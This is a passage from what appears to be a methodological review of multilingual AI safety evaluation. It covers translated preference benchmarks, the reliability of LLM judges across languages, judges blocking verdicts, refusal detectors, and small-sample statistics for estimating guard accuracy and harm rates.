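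Gureja and colleagues also had native speakers choose between the translated answers. Before the filtering and refinement, the speakers agreed with the original labels on 84% of the pairs in Hindi, 87% in Indonesian and 80% in Spanish. Afterwards, agreement rose to 94%, 95% and 98%. If every disagreement meant a reversed pair, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 68% on the first Spanish version and 79% on the final one.

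However, most of the disagreements arose because the speakers preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal, not because of translation errors. Gureja and colleagues treated these preferences as mistakes, discussed them with the annotators, and updated the labels to match what the safety pairs were meant to test. The higher agreement is therefore partly a result of that discussion, and we can't tell how much came from better translations. In one disputed Indonesian pair, one answer explains how to prepare a herbal tea for anxiety from valerian root or kava, and the other refuses. Preferring the explanation seems like a reasonable view rather than a mistake.

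Even so, the final figures limit how much of the loss translation can explain. If 6% of the pairs were still reversed, the highest figure among the three languages, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would lose 3.6 points. That is enough to account for the average loss of the prompted language models but not for the 8% loss of the classifiers. Both kinds of model also ranked the same pairs, so translation alone can't explain the difference between them, and the classifiers do seem to be worse outside English.

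M-RewardBench is less useful for low-resource languages, because its developers, Gureja and colleagues, class every language in it as medium- or high-resource. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes the data in every language as professionally translated by people, but the developers used Google Translate.

*CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, beat the original 2024 baselines. *mR3* (2025) presents a 14-billion-parameter model with an average accuracy of 85.0% over four test sets. These include M-RewardBench and its English original, so the average can't be compared directly with GPT-4 Turbo's 83.5%.

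### Test sets with answers written in the language

Several newer projects have language models answer each prompt in the target language and then compare those answers. This avoids translating the answers, which can reverse an existing label.

*IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to being native-authored. Fluent Indonesian speakers wrote or adapted its 522 prompts, and two groups of native speakers rated five answers to each. The other projects rely more on English material. For *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), native speakers translated English prompt templates and filled in local details. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark built from cultural reference works, surveys and existing datasets, with many of the prompts translated by GPT-4o.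 *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 English instructions translated by hand into six languages, including Yoruba.

| | Languages or varieties | Choice | Score from random guessing | Best accuracy in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gureja and colleagues | 23 | Better of two | 50% | 83.5% |
| Wiyono and colleagues | 1 | Better of two | 50% | 74.3% |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | 47 | Better, worse or tie | 33% | 62.6% |
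| Zhang and colleagues | 10 | Best of four | 25% | 76.5% |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | 7 | Better, worse or tie | 33% | 68.8% |

Readers can't use the last column to rank the models or the languages, because the tasks differ. The gap between M-RewardBench's 83.5% and IndoPref's 74.3% also doesn't show how much accuracy models lose on native Indonesian, because the two studies tested different models. IndoPref also compares answers from five capable language models, and these answers may be closer in quality than those in RewardBench.

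On IndoPref's safety prompts, the best accuracy was 71.3% and GPT-4.1 got 62.1%. The published percentages imply 195 safety pairs, so the margin of error is at least six points either way. Annotators rated relevance and fluency and then picked the answer they liked best. They didn't rate harm separately, so a model could lose points for preferring a safe answer that the annotators found unhelpful.

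Whitehouse and colleagues trained a small preference model whose accuracy differed widely between languages. It scored 82.1% in Turkish but 37.9% in Bangladeshi Bengali, little better than guessing at random among three options. The test set averages only about 38 pairs per language variety, so the Bengali score has a margin of error of about 15 points. That is too small to explain the whole gap between the two languages, but smaller gaps in the study could easily be noise.

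Allowing ties matters for safety because two answers to an ordinary question are often equally harmless. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie. In Yoruba, GPT-4o-mini and two large Llama models got only 6% of the safety comparisons right because they nearly always picked one answer as safer. A test that doesn't allow ties can't reveal this error. But the annotation guidelines excluded refusals, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would rank answers to dangerous requests.

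Native-authored preference data is still rare, but Indonesian isn't the only language that has some. Whitehouse and colleagues also list Pariksha, which has 200 human-written prompts in ten Indian languages. *Relic* (2025) translated three English preference datasets into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia because good preference data in those languages was scarce.

### Does a good score lead to a better-trained model?

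Developers mostly use preference models to train chat models, so a test is useful if its scores predict how that training turns out. Zhang and colleagues trained one chat model with each of 17 preference models, then measured how well the resulting chat models handled cultural questions in several languages. The preference models' accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the chat models' performance, while accuracy on CARB explained more than 60%.

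This is good evidence that a translated general test can miss what matters for a particular use. The evidence probably makes CARB look somewhat better than it is, because CARB and the final tests both reward cultural knowledge. CARB's preferred answers come from strong language models given the right cultural reference, while the rejected answers come from models given a mismatched one. GPT-4o graded some of the final tests partly on cultural relevance. Neither result shows which test would best predict whether a chat model refuses harmful requests in a new language.

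### Using sentiment when there are no preference pairs

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used up to 500 pairs of answers labelled with human preferences to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal states, to recognise the preferred answers. The probe then labelled up to 50,000 more pairs, which they used to train a chat model.

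Galatolo and Beloucif used established preference datasets for their main experiments. They also tested probes on preferences in seven high-resource languages, including German, Chinese and Japanese, and got 65% to 69% accuracy. For low-resource languages, they used AfriSenti, a collection of tweets from Africa labelled by sentiment. The probes reached more than 70% accuracy in most of its languages and 84% in Mozambican Portuguese, but only 58% to 60% in Amharic. The researchers attribute the Amharic result to the language's writing system, though the model may have seen too little Amharic.

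Sentiment accuracy shows that a model's internal states contain some usable information about meaning in a language. A model that can't distinguish praise from complaint in Amharic may also struggle to judge the quality of an Amharic answer. But sentiment is a property of one text, while a preference is a comparison between two answers to the same prompt. A refusal can sound negative and still be a better answer than a cheerful reply that contains dangerous instructions.

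The sentiment scores are also hard to interpret because Galatolo and Beloucif don't give the share of positive tweets in each language. If 70% of the tweets in a language were negative, a probe that always answered "negative" would score 70%.

To justify using sentiment accuracy as a stand-in for preference accuracy, researchers would need to show that it predicts preference accuracy in languages where they can measure both. The study can't show this because none of its seven languages with preference data are in AfriSenti. In the same study, similar probes scored 75% to 80% on one preference dataset and 58% to 62% on another, HH-RLHF. If accuracy on one preference dataset predicts accuracy on another so poorly, sentiment accuracy in Hausa is unlikely to predict preference accuracy in Hausa well.

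Galatolo and Beloucif argue that an accuracy of about 60% on HH-RLHF is close to the limit, because human annotators agree on only about 63% of its pairs. They underestimate the room for improvement. If two annotators are each right with probability p and err independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement of 63% then implies p ≈ 0.75, so a perfect probe would score about 75% against one annotator's labels. The formula for reversed pairs, with h ≈ 0.25, gives a true accuracy of about 70% for a probe that scores 60%. This calculation assumes that every pair has a correct order, which may not be true of preferences.

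### Whose preferences count?

Fluent speakers of the same language can prefer different answers, and PRISM, a preference dataset that records its annotators' backgrounds, lets researchers study these differences. Galatolo and Beloucif grouped its conversations by the annotators' location and age. In language models without alignment training, the average internal states for preferred and rejected answers were clearly different. After alignment training, the difference was much smaller or absent. They conclude that models aligned to one population's preferences are poor judges for another. The result supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because a model may still be able to rank the answers when the averages are close.

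They also trained a probe on 500 labels from PRISM annotators in Africa aged 18 to 24. A chat model trained on the probe's labels came closer to the group's preferred answers than one trained on all the group's own labels in six of eight comparisons, based on the published figures (seven according to the text). The team measured closeness by the similarity of sentence vectors, because they had no access to the original annotators and didn't want a judge model's scores to reflect other people's preferences. Similar wording doesn't mean that those annotators would like the new answers, and treating young adults from a whole continent as one group can hide a lot of disagreement.

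A biased choice of annotators can reverse a label. Suppose that 30% of a language's speakers are urban, and that 70% of urban speakers but only 40% of rural speakers prefer an informal answer. Overall, 49% of speakers prefer the informal answer, so the label should favor the formal one. But if 80% of the annotators are urban, 64% of them will prefer the informal answer. Hiring more annotators in the same proportions would only make the wrong label look more certain. Galatolo and Beloucif warn that their own method would spread such a bias from a few hundred labels to tens of thousands.

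Existing test sets often rely on very few people. PRIMEAPE had 15 annotators for seven languages, and only one person labelled each pair before review. Annotators called the two answers equally natural in 95.1% of the French comparisons but only 2.5% of the Hindi ones. The French answers may have been more alike, or the French annotators may have been more willing to call a tie. Wiyono and colleagues acknowledge that IndoPref's annotators were also few and came from a narrow range of backgrounds, although more than 200 million people speak Indonesian.

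## Using a language model to label the results

When researchers can't find enough annotators, they often use a judge model to label the prompts in a test set, as in RabakBench, or chat models' answers. The judge model costs little per item and accepts text in almost any language. But nobody knows how accurate its labels are in Wolof, for example, until Wolof speakers have checked some of them.

### Setting up a judge

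Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used GPT-5.2 to grade chat models' answers to MultiJail's harmful prompts in ten languages. Their instructions give the judge a role, a safety policy, a scoring rubric, and the prompt and answer to assess. The judge returns a one-sentence reason and a score:

- 5: a clear refusal
- 4: a refusal with only general information
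- 3: a refusal that includes some usable details
- 2: partly usable harmful guidance
- 1: step-by-step harmful instructions
- 0: an irrelevant, incoherent or missing answer

The researchers counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe and scores of 1 to 3 as unsafe. The cut-off can change the harm rate a lot. If 10% of a model's answers score 1, 5% score 2 and 10% score 3, its harm rate is 25% under this rule, but 15% if a score of 3, a refusal that leaks some details, counts as safe.

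A rubric also needs a rule for incoherent answers, which small models often produce in languages they handle poorly. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful answers, 50 clear refusals and 30 incoherent answers. If the incoherent ones count as safe, as the judge's instructions in the LASA study implied, the harm rate is 20%. Zhang and colleagues treated such answers as missing, which would make the rate 20 out of 70, or 29%. Azime and colleagues gave their judge a separate category for answers that fail to help only because they are badly written. Using that category would keep the harm rate at 20% but show that the model properly refused only half of the requests.

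Researchers usually write the instructions in English, even when the text to be judged is in another language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did this because English instructions had given better results in earlier work. They also found that asking GPT-4o to explain its grades made it more consistent across languages, while a more detailed rubric didn't reliably help.

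### Why judges appeal most where speakers are scarce

Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million answers. At one minute each, people would need nearly 32,000 hours to label them. Azime and colleagues had a judge assess 2,500 answers from each of ten models. Labeling those by hand would still take about 400 hours and require speakers of ten African languages.

A team working in English that distrusts its judge model can hire more annotators within days. In a language with few trained annotators, a judge model may be the only affordable option, but its accuracy is often less certain because it was trained on less text in that language and there are fewer human labels to test it against.

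### Verdicts on the same content in different languages

A reliable judge should give the same verdict on an answer and on a faithful translation of it. Fu and Liu tested this with five models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Aya-Expanse-32B, which its developers trained specifically for multilingual use. The tests covered 25 languages and five tasks (answering questions, mathematics, summarising, dialogue and translation). Each task used the same content in every language it covered. The models either marked an answer correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5.

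Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, treating each language as a rater. They report an average of about 0.3. The plain mean of their published values is lower, at 0.24 for the yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades. Neither a larger model nor multilingual training reliably raised consistency. In the mathematics task, Llama's verdicts in Telugu and English had a kappa of 0.002, so they agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

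Kappa can be very low when nearly all verdicts are the same, so these low figures need careful reading. Every answer in the test was a reference answer, which the study treats as correct, so a good judge would accept nearly all of them. We can calculate how often a judge's verdicts in two languages agreed from its acceptance rate and its kappa.

| Judge and task | Reference answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Implied agreement between two languages |
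|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, answering questions | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summarising | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-4o has a much higher kappa here even though its verdicts changed more often between languages. It rejected about a third of the reference summaries and tended to reject the same ones in each language. GPT-3.5 rejected few, but mostly different ones in each language. If the references are correct, a high kappa on this test means that the judge makes the same mistakes in each language.

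Fu and Liu's results are still good evidence that the language of an answer affects a judge's verdict. They don't show how often a judge accepts bad answers, because the test didn't include any. None of the tasks concerned safety, and the five models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Consistency is not agreement with people

A judge can be consistent across languages and still be wrong. For example, if it labels every figure of speech about death a suicide threat, it will make the same mistake in English, Malay and Tamil. A judge that labels 90% of the answers correctly in each of two languages may give matching labels on as few as 80% of them, if its errors all fall on different items, or on as many as 100%, if they all fall on the same ones.

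But the two measures are more useful together. For yes-or-no verdicts on translated answers,

accuracy in the new language ≥ accuracy in English + consistency with English − 1.

If a judge is right on 95% of English answers and gives the same verdict on 90% of their Swahili translations, it must be right on at least 85% of the translations. A team could calculate this minimum without new Swahili labels, as long as the correct label for each answer stays the same after translation. However, it applies only to translated answers, and answers that a chat model writes in poor Swahili may be much harder to judge.

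### How many studies check their judge

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on computational linguistics. A keyword search found 650 papers on language models as judges. Only 49 of them also mentioned low-resource or multilingual settings, and 33 of those actually used a model to evaluate output. (The search could miss a paper whose abstract named only a particular language, such as Swahili, so 33 is probably an undercount.)

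Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human judgments or existing correct labels in at least one language. Two, including Fu and Liu's, checked only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight didn't check it at all. Three of those eight used the judge on text in low-resource languages. One relied on GPT-4o alone to assess Nepali, citing earlier work on the model's multilingual abilities as justification.

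The survey concludes that researchers still validate judges mostly in English, but its own paper-by-paper table shows wider coverage. Of the 23 papers with a check, 15 covered all their languages, three covered some, two covered only English, and three didn't specify which languages. However, some of the 15 published only a pooled figure, which can hide a poor result in one language.

The bigger problem is that the 33 papers cover so few languages. The only sub-Saharan African languages are Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba, and there are no Indigenous languages of the Americas. Only four of the papers concern safety or toxicity, and only one of those compared its judges with correct labels. The other three used a judge to score replies to hate speech in English, Spanish, Italian and Basque, without comparing its scores with people's.

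### The case for trusting safety verdicts

Recent safety studies report much better agreement between language models and people. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, two of the authors labeled 300 answers, which came from giving three chat models ten prompts in each of ten languages. Their safe-or-unsafe labels matched GPT-5.2's on 93.2% and 96.6% of the answers, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.83.

Two smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas between native speakers and its judge of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) compared a judge with people on 1,280 samples and found average agreement of over 92% across ten languages, without correcting for chance.

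Safety verdicts may well be easier for a language model than many other judgments. The judge often only has to decide whether a model refused a dangerous request or carried it out, which it can do without noticing every grammatical error. Most answers in Zhang and colleagues' data scored 1 or 5, so few were borderline. In one study covered by the survey, GPT-4o's agreement with people (kappa) was 0.42 on whether a summary made an assumption about gender, but only 0.03 on the summary's quality.

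Obvious refusals and blatant requests can make a judge look more accurate than it is. Refusals are easy to recognise, and earlier experiments showed that an apology alone can lead a judge to rate an answer as safer. Agreement on blatant requests is also weak evidence that a judge can correctly label a refusal that leaks a few useful details, or a request whose danger depends on local knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence is also weaker for low-resource languages than the overall kappas suggest. Native speakers assessed the answers in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but answers in the other languages were assessed using Google Translate. The table shows the two evaluators' average kappa for each language.

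| How people read the answers | Kappa with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| In English | 0.96 |
| With native speakers | Thai 0.80, Chinese 0.73, Bengali 0.73 |
| With Google Translate | Arabic, Korean and Swahili 1.00, Vietnamese 0.88, Italian 0.82, Javanese 0.74 |

Agreement averaged 0.91 in the languages that relied on Google Translate and 0.75 in those with native speakers. Translation may have removed some of the ambiguity that native speakers noticed, but the difference could also be chance, since there were only 30 answers per language. Even with perfect agreement on 30 answers, the true rate of disagreement could be about 10%. The published figures imply that between 12% and 22% of the 300 answers were harmful, or only about four to seven per language. (The overall kappas listed with these results are 0.82 and 0.93, which don't match the 0.80 and 0.83 given elsewhere for what appears to be the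 same sample.)

A low harm rate can also be quite uncertain even when the judges largely agree. Zhang and colleagues also had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 9,450 of the answers. The three judges had a kappa of 0.75, and all ranked the three chat models in the same order. But GPT-4o mini's harm rate was 6.6% by GPT-5.2's grades and 9.7% by Claude's, which is almost 50% higher.

### When the judge gives no verdict

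Judge models have their own safety filters, which can stop them from assessing harmful text. When Azime and colleagues tested possible judges for AfriGuard, many requests returned no verdict. They retried each blocked request up to three times and published the share that still failed.

| Judge | Unsafe prompts, African languages | Unsafe prompts, English | Safe prompts, African languages | Safe prompts, English |
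|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.8% | 62.9% | 10.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.3% | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini's results pose the most serious problem for comparing languages, because it blocked seven times as many judgments on unsafe prompts in the African languages as on their English versions. The team stopped testing Claude early to save money and chose GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge. GPT-5.6 Sol always returned a verdict, but that doesn't necessarily make its verdicts more accurate.

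Dropping the blocked items can bias the results if harmful answers are more likely to trigger the filter. For example, suppose a chat model gives 40 harmful and 60 safe answers to 100 unsafe prompts in an African language, and the same numbers in English. The judge correctly labels every answer its filter lets through, but the filter blocks 36 items in the African language and five in English, close to Gemini's rates.

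| | African language | English |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, of which blocked | 40, of which 24 | 40, of which 4 |
| Safe answers, of which blocked | 60, of which 12 | 60, of which 1 |
| Verdicts left | 64 | 95 |
| Measured harm rate | 16/64 = 25% | 36/95 = 38% |

The model is equally harmful in both languages, yet it now looks 13 percentage points safer in the African one. In general, if h is the true harm rate, and the judge blocks a share b₁ of the harmful answers and b₂ of the safe ones,

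measured harm rate = h(1 − b₁) / [h(1 − b₁) + (1 − h)(1 − b₂)].

This equals h for every harm rate only when b₁ and b₂ are the same. The bias can also go the other way, because the most blatant prompts may be both the most likely to trigger the judge's filter and the easiest for the chat model to refuse. If the 36 blocked items included only four harmful answers and 32 refusals, the measured harm rate would be 36/64, or 56%. Azime and colleagues' figures don't include the blocked answers' true labels, so we can't tell which way the bias would go.

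Researchers can at least calculate how much the missing items could affect the harm rate by counting them all first as safe and then as harmful. In the example, the harm rate would be between 16% and 52% in the African language and between 36% and 41% in English. The English range falls entirely within the other, so the comparison is inconclusive. With a block rate of 0.1%, the range would be only a tenth of a percentage point wide.

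Zhang and colleagues treated invalid or missing answers as missing at random, which assumes that the gaps don't depend on how harmful the answers would have been. Only 0.7% of their data was affected, so the assumption can hardly change the overall results. But if most of the gaps were in one of the ten languages, they could make up nearly 7% of the answers in that language, which is higher than the harm rate of many models in the study.

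### Adding more judges

Using judges from different developers reduces the dependence on any one model's quirks. Of the 33 papers in the survey, 15 relied on a single family of models, and ten used only GPT models. This is a particular concern when the family also includes the model under test, because judges tend to favour their own output. In AfriGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol graded the answers, and GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family, came first. Luna's lead over the best African-adapted model, 92% to about 56%, is probably too large for this bias to explain, but using a judge from another developer could have ruled it out.

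Fu and Liu recommend a majority vote. Their vote among Llama, Qwen and Aya was usually more consistent across languages than the worst of the three, but according to their published values, it beat the best single model in only two of ten comparisons. A vote is therefore useful when a team doesn't know which judge is bad, but a team that could identify the best judge would often do better to use it alone.

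As with human annotators, voting can't correct errors that all the judges share. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of items, the majority would be wrong on 10.4% if their errors were independent. But if half of each judge's errors came from the same difficult items, such as those with local slang that all three misinterpret, the majority would be wrong on 13.1%. Adding more judges would bring this closer to 10% but never below it. In a language with little text online, judges from different developers were probably trained on much the same few sources, so their errors may overlap more than in English.

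When all three judges make the same error, their verdict looks the same as a correct unanimous one, so agreement between them doesn't reveal the error. If two of the judges block requests to label the most harmful answers, the third alone decides those cases.

### Translating into English before judging

A team could instead translate each answer into English and give the judge the translation. Judges generally work best in English, and Gemini's block rates suggest that they might also return a verdict more often. This evidence is indirect, because AfriGuard's English prompts were the originals, not machine translations, and the answers to them were also in English.

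Translating answers for the judge can introduce errors. The translator may soften an answer or refuse to translate it, as can happen with prompts, and it may also turn incoherent Wolof into fluent English. The judge could then label an answer harmful when no Wolof speaker could have followed it, or label gibberish a proper refusal. This matters for smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 74 out of 100 for language quality in English but only 8 in AfriGuard's African languages.

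Researchers could test whether translation helps by having native speakers label a sample of original answers, then comparing those labels with the judge's verdicts on the originals and on the translations. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Azime and colleagues ran this comparison. The high agreement in Zhang and colleagues' translated languages doesn't show whether translation helps, because the people labeling those answers also relied on translations.

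### Training a small refusal detector

A small classifier can run on a team's own computers and won't refuse to process harmful text. Azime and colleagues trained one to predict from a prompt and an answer whether the answer is a refusal. Its F1 was above 90% in English and the African languages, while an existing multilingual detector stayed below 70%. That detector wasn't trained for African languages and reads only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it may miss the end of a long answer.

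The new detector's F1 score may be misleading because the team paired every unsafe prompt in AfriGuard with a refusal and every safe prompt with a helpful answer. A detector could therefore get a perfect score by recognising unsafe prompts and ignoring the answers. The test data follows the same pattern, so the F1 score can't show whether the detector learned this shortcut.

When the team ran both detectors on real chat models' answers, the new detector found more refusals in the African languages. Azime and colleagues suggest that its longer reading limit partly explains this. But a detector that relied on the prompt would also report many refusals to unsafe prompts, including prompts the chat model had obeyed. Researchers could test for this reliance by pairing unsafe prompts with harmful answers, and safe prompts with unnecessary refusals.

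Even a perfect refusal detector would not be enough to determine whether an answer is harmful. An answer can refuse in its first sentence and give dangerous instructions in the next, or it can fail to refuse but be harmless because it makes no sense.

### Checking the judge with people in every language

The survey recommends that, for each language, researchers have people label at least a small sample and publish confidence estimates. Human labeling is the only one of these remedies that can expose an error shared by all the judges, but it is also the hardest to carry out in the languages where the judge seemed most useful.

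Azime and colleagues checked GPT-5.6 Sol's labels in three of their ten languages. Reviewers agreed with 92% of its safety behaviour labels in Amharic, 96% in Swahili and 90% in Yoruba. These three languages have far more text online than Wolof, Twi or Oromo, which the team didn't check. MADLAD, a large collection of web text, has about 5 megabytes of Wolof, compared with 2,400 of Swahili. The reviewers also judged whether the model's label was right instead of labelling the answers themselves, which can make people more inclined to accept the label.

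A useful sample needs independent labels, answers from every chat model being compared, and enough harmful answers to estimate how many the judge misses. Researchers can use such a sample to correct the judge's results statistically, though 30 answers per language will often be too few.

The sample should also include items that the judge blocked. Gemini left 354 unsafe native-language items without a verdict, or about 35 per language. People could label all of them in about six hours for about $71, assuming one minute per item and pay of $12 an hour.

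## Estimating accuracy from few human labels

Suppose that Wolof speakers label 50 prompts as harmful, and a guard catches 40 of them. Its measured recall is 80%, but another 50 prompts would give a somewhat different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. One such method, the Wilson interval, suits small samples. With k successes out of n and z = 1.96, it is

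[k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²).

For 40 out of 50, this gives about 67% to 89%. The guard may miss one harmful prompt in nine or one in three.

### Where the usual formula fails

Most researchers who report a margin of error use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured share. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. For 40 out of 50, it gives 69% to 91%, which is roughly right. But if the guard catches all 50 prompts, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty. A guard with a true recall of 98% would catch all 50 in 36% of samples, and even one that misses nearly 6% of harmful prompts would do so in 5% of samples.

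Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which resamples the results many times to see how much the average varies, also gave intervals that were too narrow. The Wilson interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every size, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely.

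These simulations assume the questions are independent. AfriGuard's unsafe prompts are not, because each scenario supplies two of them. If results within a pair have a correlation of 0.5, 50 prompts carry only as much information as 33 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard adjustment for such clusters also gives intervals that are too narrow in small tests. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every test size.

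Estimating false positive rates takes larger samples because the useful values are so low. The guard in the first section's example would need a rate of about 0.8% to reach 50% precision when 1% of prompts are harmful. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, a team would need to test the guard on 373 safe prompts with no false alarms. A guard with a true rate of 0.4%, half the maximum, would pass this test only 22% of the time.

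### Comparing two guards

Distinguishing a recall of 80% from one of 85% takes about 900 harmful prompts per guard if each guard gets its own prompts. The calculation is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05²,

where 1.96 sets the chance of a false finding at 5% and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%.

Running both guards on the same prompts takes fewer labels. Prompts that both catch or both miss don't favour either guard, so the comparison depends only on the prompts where they disagree. If one guard alone catches 10% of the prompts and the other alone catches 5%, about 470 prompts are enough. Each label also counts for both guards, so the test needs 470 labels instead of the 1,800 needed for two separate sets of 900 prompts. The saving is smaller when the guards tend to miss different prompts. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree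 on 29% of the prompts, and the test would need about 900 prompts.

With 50 prompts, even a large lead can be due to chance. Suppose guard A catches eight prompts that B misses, and B catches two that A misses. A leads by 12 points, but if two equally good guards disagreed on ten prompts, the split would be at least this uneven 11% of the time.

For an interval around the difference, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. Later simulations in Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) favour the Bonett–Price interval, an adjusted version of the usual formula that was faster and had better coverage in the worst cases. Both studies advise against the bootstrap for small tests.

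The interval for F1 has to be calculated differently because F1 isn't an average over prompts. The effect of one extra false alarm depends on all the other results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend adding one to each of the four counts (harmful prompts caught and missed, safe prompts flagged and let through), drawing thousands of sets of true shares that are plausible given those counts, and calculating F1 for each set. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. For a guard that catches 20 harmful prompts, misses 5, wrongly flags 2 safe ones and lets 23 through, F1 is 0.85 and the interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.92. The interval extends further below 0.85 than above it, which a single "plus or minus" figure would hide.

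### Correcting for a judge's errors

When people can label only 100 answers but a judge model can label thousands, it is tempting to use the judge's labels and correct for its mistakes. The starting point is the relation between observed and true rates from the discussion of alignment methods. Writing the false positive rate as 1 − specificity and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

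observed + specificity − 1 = (recall + specificity − 1) × true,

and therefore

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and is well known in medical screening. If a judge flags 30% of a chat model's answers and has a recall of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, the true harm rate is 0.20/0.50, or 40%. The formula can also estimate a guard's accuracy if the judge marks each of the guard's verdicts as right or wrong. Recall is then the share of right verdicts that the judge marks as right, and specificity is the share of wrong verdicts that it marks as wrong.

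The judge's recall and specificity have to come from a calibration sample in the new language, a set of items that both people and the judge have labelled. In this example, using the judge's English values instead would make the estimate slightly worse. If those values are 0.9 and 0.95, the correction gives 0.25/0.85, or 29%, whereas the uncorrected estimate was 30% and the true rate is 40%. The estimate would also look more trustworthy, because the team could say that it had corrected for the judge's errors.

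No published test seems to have measured how using English error rates affects a harm estimate in another language, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* examines a similar shortcut, applying a judge's error rates on one chat model to another. In one case study with biology questions, this made the better model look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. In a simulation, when the judge's quality differed enough between the two models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one. Changing the language could plausibly alter a judge's errors at least as much as changing the chat model.

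### What the correction costs in labels

A calibration sample from the right language removes this problem but adds uncertainty of its own, because the recall and specificity are themselves estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance of the corrected rate. With n judge-labelled answers and a calibration sample of m₁ harmful and m₀ safe answers, it is

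[observed × (1 − observed)/n + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + true² × recall × (1 − recall)/m₁] / (recall + specificity − 1)².

More judge labels shrink only the first term. In the running example, a margin of error of ±5 points would take about 920 human labels with the judge, however many answers it graded, but only about 370 without it. Using the judge would make the estimate worse because the correction divides by 0.5, which doubles any error in the numerator. If the judge's recall and specificity were both 0.95, about 90 human labels would be enough.

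*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an example in which about 200 calibration labels narrow the full width of the interval to less than ten percentage points. But the estimated true rate in that example is zero, so half of the interval falls below zero and is cut off. Estimating most harm rates this precisely would take more labels.

The correction becomes unstable as recall + specificity − 1 approaches zero, where the judge's labels no longer depend on whether an answer is harmful. Suppose the judge has a recall of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.9, and flags 14% of answers. The corrected harm rate is 0.04/0.10, or 40%. If the specificity estimate from the calibration sample were 0.93 instead, the corrected rate would be 54%, and if it were 0.87, the rate would be 14%.

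Denominators this small do occur. In the biology case study, one judge's denominator was 0.09 on one chat model's answers, with an interval that included zero, and 0.38 on another's. GPT-4's implied error rates in the Alignment Prism experiment give denominators of 0.33 to 0.40. A team should therefore check the denominator and its interval before using the correction. More judge labels won't help if the interval includes zero.

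### Adding the average gap

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the same two sets of labels but doesn't need the judge's recall or specificity. It takes the judge's average over many items and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on a few:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge's label) on the small set.

Suppose a chat model has given 1,000 answers, and speakers label a random 100 of them and find 40 harmful. The judge catches 24 of those 40 and wrongly flags 7 of the other 60, so it flags 31 of the 100. The average gap between the speakers' labels and the judge's is 0.40 − 0.31 = 0.09. The judge flags 30% of the remaining 900 answers, so the estimated harmful rate is 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.39.

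A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the small set).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones, and here it is about 0.49. The table shows each method's estimate from the same data, with margins of error from the usual large-sample formulas.

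| Method | Estimated harm rate | Margin of error, either way |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels alone | 30% | 3 points, without allowing for the judge's bias |
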